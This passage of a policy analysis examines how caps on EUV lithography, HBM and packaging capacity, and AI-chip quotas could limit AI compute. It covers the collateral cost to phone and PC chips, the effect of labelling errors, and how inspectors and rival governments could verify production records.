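| Non-AI products hit | Phone and PC processors, much DRAM | The same under a total limit; few under an accurate AI-only limit | Chips near the threshold, such as top gaming cards | Rendering farms and research computers |
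| How AI capacity could escape | Outbidding, upgrades, DUV | False labels, DUV | Accelerators without HBM, smuggling through resellers | Small, secret or military sites |

Estimates of the number of factories vary with what they count. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that dozens of highly advanced factories produce AI hardware. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run TSMC's 5 nm process, which was used to make most AI chips in 2025.

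There are far more data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. Many contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to confirm that. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, so it looks manageable to inspect the large data centres but not all the small ones.

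### What each unit taken from AI costs other buyers

If AI uses a share s of EUV capacity, and a cap cuts every user by the same percentage, other buyers lose this much for each unit that AI loses:

units lost by others = (1 − s) ÷ s

| AI's share of what the rule limits | Units others lose per unit AI loses |
|---|---|
| 15% (low estimate for all EUV, 2026) | 5.7 |
| 25% (main estimate for all EUV, 2026) | 3 |
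| 40% (high estimate for all EUV, 2026) | 1.5 |
| 60% (roughly AI's share of N3, 2026) | 0.67 |
| 86% (forecast share of N3, 2027) | 0.16 |
| 90% (HBM and CoWoS packaging, 2025) | 0.11 |

The last row is the best argument for controlling HBM and packaging. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts AI's share of advanced logic wafers that year at about 12%, so a proportional cut in those wafers would have taken about seven from other buyers for each one it took from AI. A proportional cut in HBM would have taken at most a ninth of a unit from other buyers for each unit it took from AI.

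A limit on N3 alone would also have a low ratio, but AI companies could respond by using N2 or 5 nm instead.

The ratio improves as AI's share grows, but it overstates the advantage of a late cap over an early one, because AI's growth can itself take capacity from other products. If AI went from 25% to 60% of a fixed stock of scanners, other products would lose nearly half their capacity before the cap took anything from AI.

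In practice AI companies would probably lose a smaller percentage than everyone else, because they can pay more. If k is AI's percentage cut divided by everyone else's, the ratio becomes:

units lost by others = (1 − s) ÷ (k × s)

If AI accounts for 25% of EUV work, everyone else loses six units of work for each unit AI loses when k is a half, and 12 when k is a quarter. In the second case, a cap that removed 10% of all EUV work would cut AI's work by 3% and everyone else's by 12%. If AI's share were 60%, everyone else would lose 1.3 units for each AI unit when k is a half, and 2.7 when k is a quarter.

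Nobody has measured k, but it is probably well below one while phone makers still have wafers to give up. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis calls the smartphone industry a "release valve", because weak demand for phones frees wafers for AI. SemiAnalysis expected strong demand to push TSMC's N3 production above 100% of nominal capacity in late 2026.

### How labelling errors weaken an AI-only cap

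A quota on AI exposures does not reduce the exposures available for other products if inspectors label every exposure correctly. Suppose the world does 100 units of EUV work, 25 of them for AI, and a quota cuts the AI work by one tenth, to 22.5 units.

| Labelling errors | Change in AI work | Loss to wrongly labelled products |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | None |
| 10% of AI work passes as non-AI | None | None |
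| 5% of other work counts as AI | −2.5 | 3.75 |
| Both errors | None | 3.75 |

*Derived estimates. They assume that chipmakers drop the wrongly labelled products first, because AI chips earn more.*

Failing to count a tenth of the EUV work done for AI chips is enough to cancel the whole cut. If the quota also counts some ordinary chips as AI chips, it hurts some buyers of ordinary chips without slowing AI at all, though chipmakers could use the freed scanners for other non-AI products.

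The same errors do much less damage to a quota that only blocks growth. Suppose AI companies want to double their use from 25 units to 50, and the quota holds them at 25. If records miss a tenth of their use, they can reach 27.8 units, so the quota still prevents almost 90% of the growth. Governments with imperfect records should therefore prefer freezing AI's EUV use early, when a freeze would still block a lot of growth, to trimming it slightly later.

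Sorting wafers by customer is a likely source of error. Epoch AI assigns the wafers for TPUs to Google and those for Trainium chips to Amazon, even though Broadcom works on the TPU and Marvell and Alchip have supported Trainium. A regulator could group AI accelerators and ordinary networking chips under the same customer's name. Sorting by chip design avoids this problem.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is optimistic about that approach, noting that foundries can see much of their customers' designs and that experts can infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking it apart. Taking apart a finished chip comes too late to prevent the exposures, but it would still reveal a false label. A regulator could then deduct the missing exposures from the company's next quota.

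### What verification researchers think is feasible

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new AI chips with today's methods because so few companies make HBM, EUV machines and advanced logic. The small number of factories also means governments could halt production if tracking failed.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether this is technically possible. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and don't model how the United States and China would check each other. Of the eight proposals they compare, six include tracking chip production. Only two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and the same two would cap chip production.

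Barnett and colleagues rate how ready each measure is. "High" means there is no technical obstacle, "medium" means the measure would take significant effort to put into practice, and "low" means it has no working prototype.

| Measure | Readiness | Likely effect on phone chips |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for new chip factories | High | None |
| Restricting equipment and materials | Medium | Shortages, unless exemptions work |
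| Inspecting factories | Medium | Little |
| Verifiably shutting factories down | High | Those factories make none |
| Checking that new AI chips contain control hardware | Low | None |

*The last column is an inference from the earlier sections.*

Barnett and colleagues also describe a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which they think rival countries could easily verify. Satellites and electricity monitoring can confirm that a factory has shut down, but they can't show which chips a working factory makes. The moratorium is therefore easy to check from outside only if the factories stop making phone processors too. The production halt that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on as a fallback has the same problem.

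*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate the most chips a factory could produce from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. For EUV, this estimate would be a loose upper limit. A scanner can expose about 30,000 N3 wafers a year at Patel's 75 wafers an hour, or 87,000 at ASML's rated 220. To be safe, inspectors would have to use the higher figure. A factory with 20 scanners might make 600,000 wafers a year, but the estimate from its machine count would be 1.7 million.

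Inspectors could use such a limit to confirm that a factory was too small to be a serious threat, but not that a large one was reporting honestly. They also couldn't use it to learn how many of the wafers are for AI. To find that out, they could examine sample chips partway through production, as Wasil and colleagues also suggest.

Inspectors would have to count DUV machines as well. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 advanced DUV scanners in 2024, enough for several million 7 nm-class wafers. Huawei aims to make 1.6 million AI dies in 2026. If each wafer yielded only 12 good dies, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers, a small fraction of what those scanners could print.

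Lithography is therefore not Huawei's main constraint. The institute also names memory and packaging as bottlenecks, and estimates that China produces only 1 to 2% as much as the US-led chip industry. So DUV is a minor way around an EUV cap today, but China could greatly expand its output with the scanners it has.

A register based on ASML's sales would also miss machines from other suppliers. CNAS (2025) reports that China has an EUV prototype and that its largest foundry, SMIC, is testing a DUV machine from the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng. CNAS stresses that such machines take years to become commercially useful, so governments have time to extend the register.

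### A loose machine ceiling with a chip quota beneath it

Governments could combine a quota on AI chips with a ceiling on EUV machines, set high enough to leave room for phones, PCs and ordinary memory. The quota would limit AI day to day, and the ceiling would limit how much AI hardware chipmakers could produce if the quota collapsed.

Suppose the world has 400 scanners and a quota limits AI chips to 75 of them. If every chipmaker broke the quota and printed only AI chips, AI's EUV work could rise to 5.3 times the permitted level. A ceiling of 300 scanners in total would only reduce that to four times, and it would take 100 scanners away from other products.

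A ceiling on HBM and packaging capacity would back up the quota with less disruption than a ceiling on EUV machines, because it would affect very few phones or PCs. If factories had only enough equipment to make vias and package accelerators for the quota, any extra processors would sit unused until someone built more equipment. But AI companies could switch to accelerators without HBM, which a ceiling on EUV machines would still limit.

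The machine ceiling could start at ASML's planned output, about 110 machines in 2028, so that phone makers would lose nothing as long as the quota worked. If a country excluded inspectors, governments could stop deliveries there, but withholding service would act faster. The American Enterprise Institute says that China's DUV scanners need specialist maintenance about every six months, often from ASML.

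*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a reason to start with the factories. Tracking new chips looks considerably easier than finding those already sold, and once AI hardware is widespread, governments might never be able to reverse the spread.

Neither a quota nor a ceiling affects chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by a recall of some chips to add control hardware. Chips sold through small resellers would be the hardest to find. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a few major distributors supply a scattered, worldwide network of resellers. It suggests tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping records and the data centre's intake forms.

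Limits on clusters would have to tighten quickly if research on AI algorithms continued. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep the same ability out of reach, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall after a year to about five chips at the slow rate, or to less than one at the fast rate. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because new training methods let many small sites train a model together.

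### Whose records each side would have to trust

ASML and the Dutch government hold the best records of scanner deliveries. Chipmakers hold the records of what each scanner printed, and data-centre owners know what their chips are doing. In an agreement between the United States and China, Washington would distrust SMIC's logs and Beijing would distrust TSMC's.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for data centres. One solution it proposes is to attach monitoring devices that both sides have examined, so neither has to trust the other's chips. Precise measurement might take one device per AI chip, which would mean millions in total. Using fewer devices increases the margin of error, which is acceptable only if a small amount of undeclared computing isn't a major concern.

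Monitoring scanners this way would be a much smaller job, because there are only a few hundred EUV machines in the world, plus several hundred DUV machines in China. Baker assumes that inspectors could measure a factory's output by monitoring what goes into and out of its machines, without interrupting production, but no chipmaker has publicly tested this. ASML would also have to let engineers from both governments examine equipment whose design it guards closely.

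Interviews with staff could provide a check that doesn't depend on instruments. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to a chip's masks, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Interviews are weaker evidence when a government is behind the change, because it could restrict the work to a small group and watch them closely.

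National intelligence agencies could help detect violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that other countries could rely on the United States to look for Chinese violations and on China to look for American ones, since each has a strong reason to expose the other.

Military data centres are particularly hard to monitor. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let inspectors track the chips there, and that countries expecting a ban may stockpile chips in advance. Good production records would help, because inspectors could subtract the number of new chips declared from the number made. This would give them the maximum number of new chips a military site could be hiding, without entering the site.

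Those records would come mostly from ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, all based in the United States or in places that depend on it for security. Four or five matching sets of records might satisfy Washington, but Beijing could suspect that the companies had coordinated them. China would probably insist on sending its own inspectors to TSMC's factories, which Taiwan would find very hard to accept.
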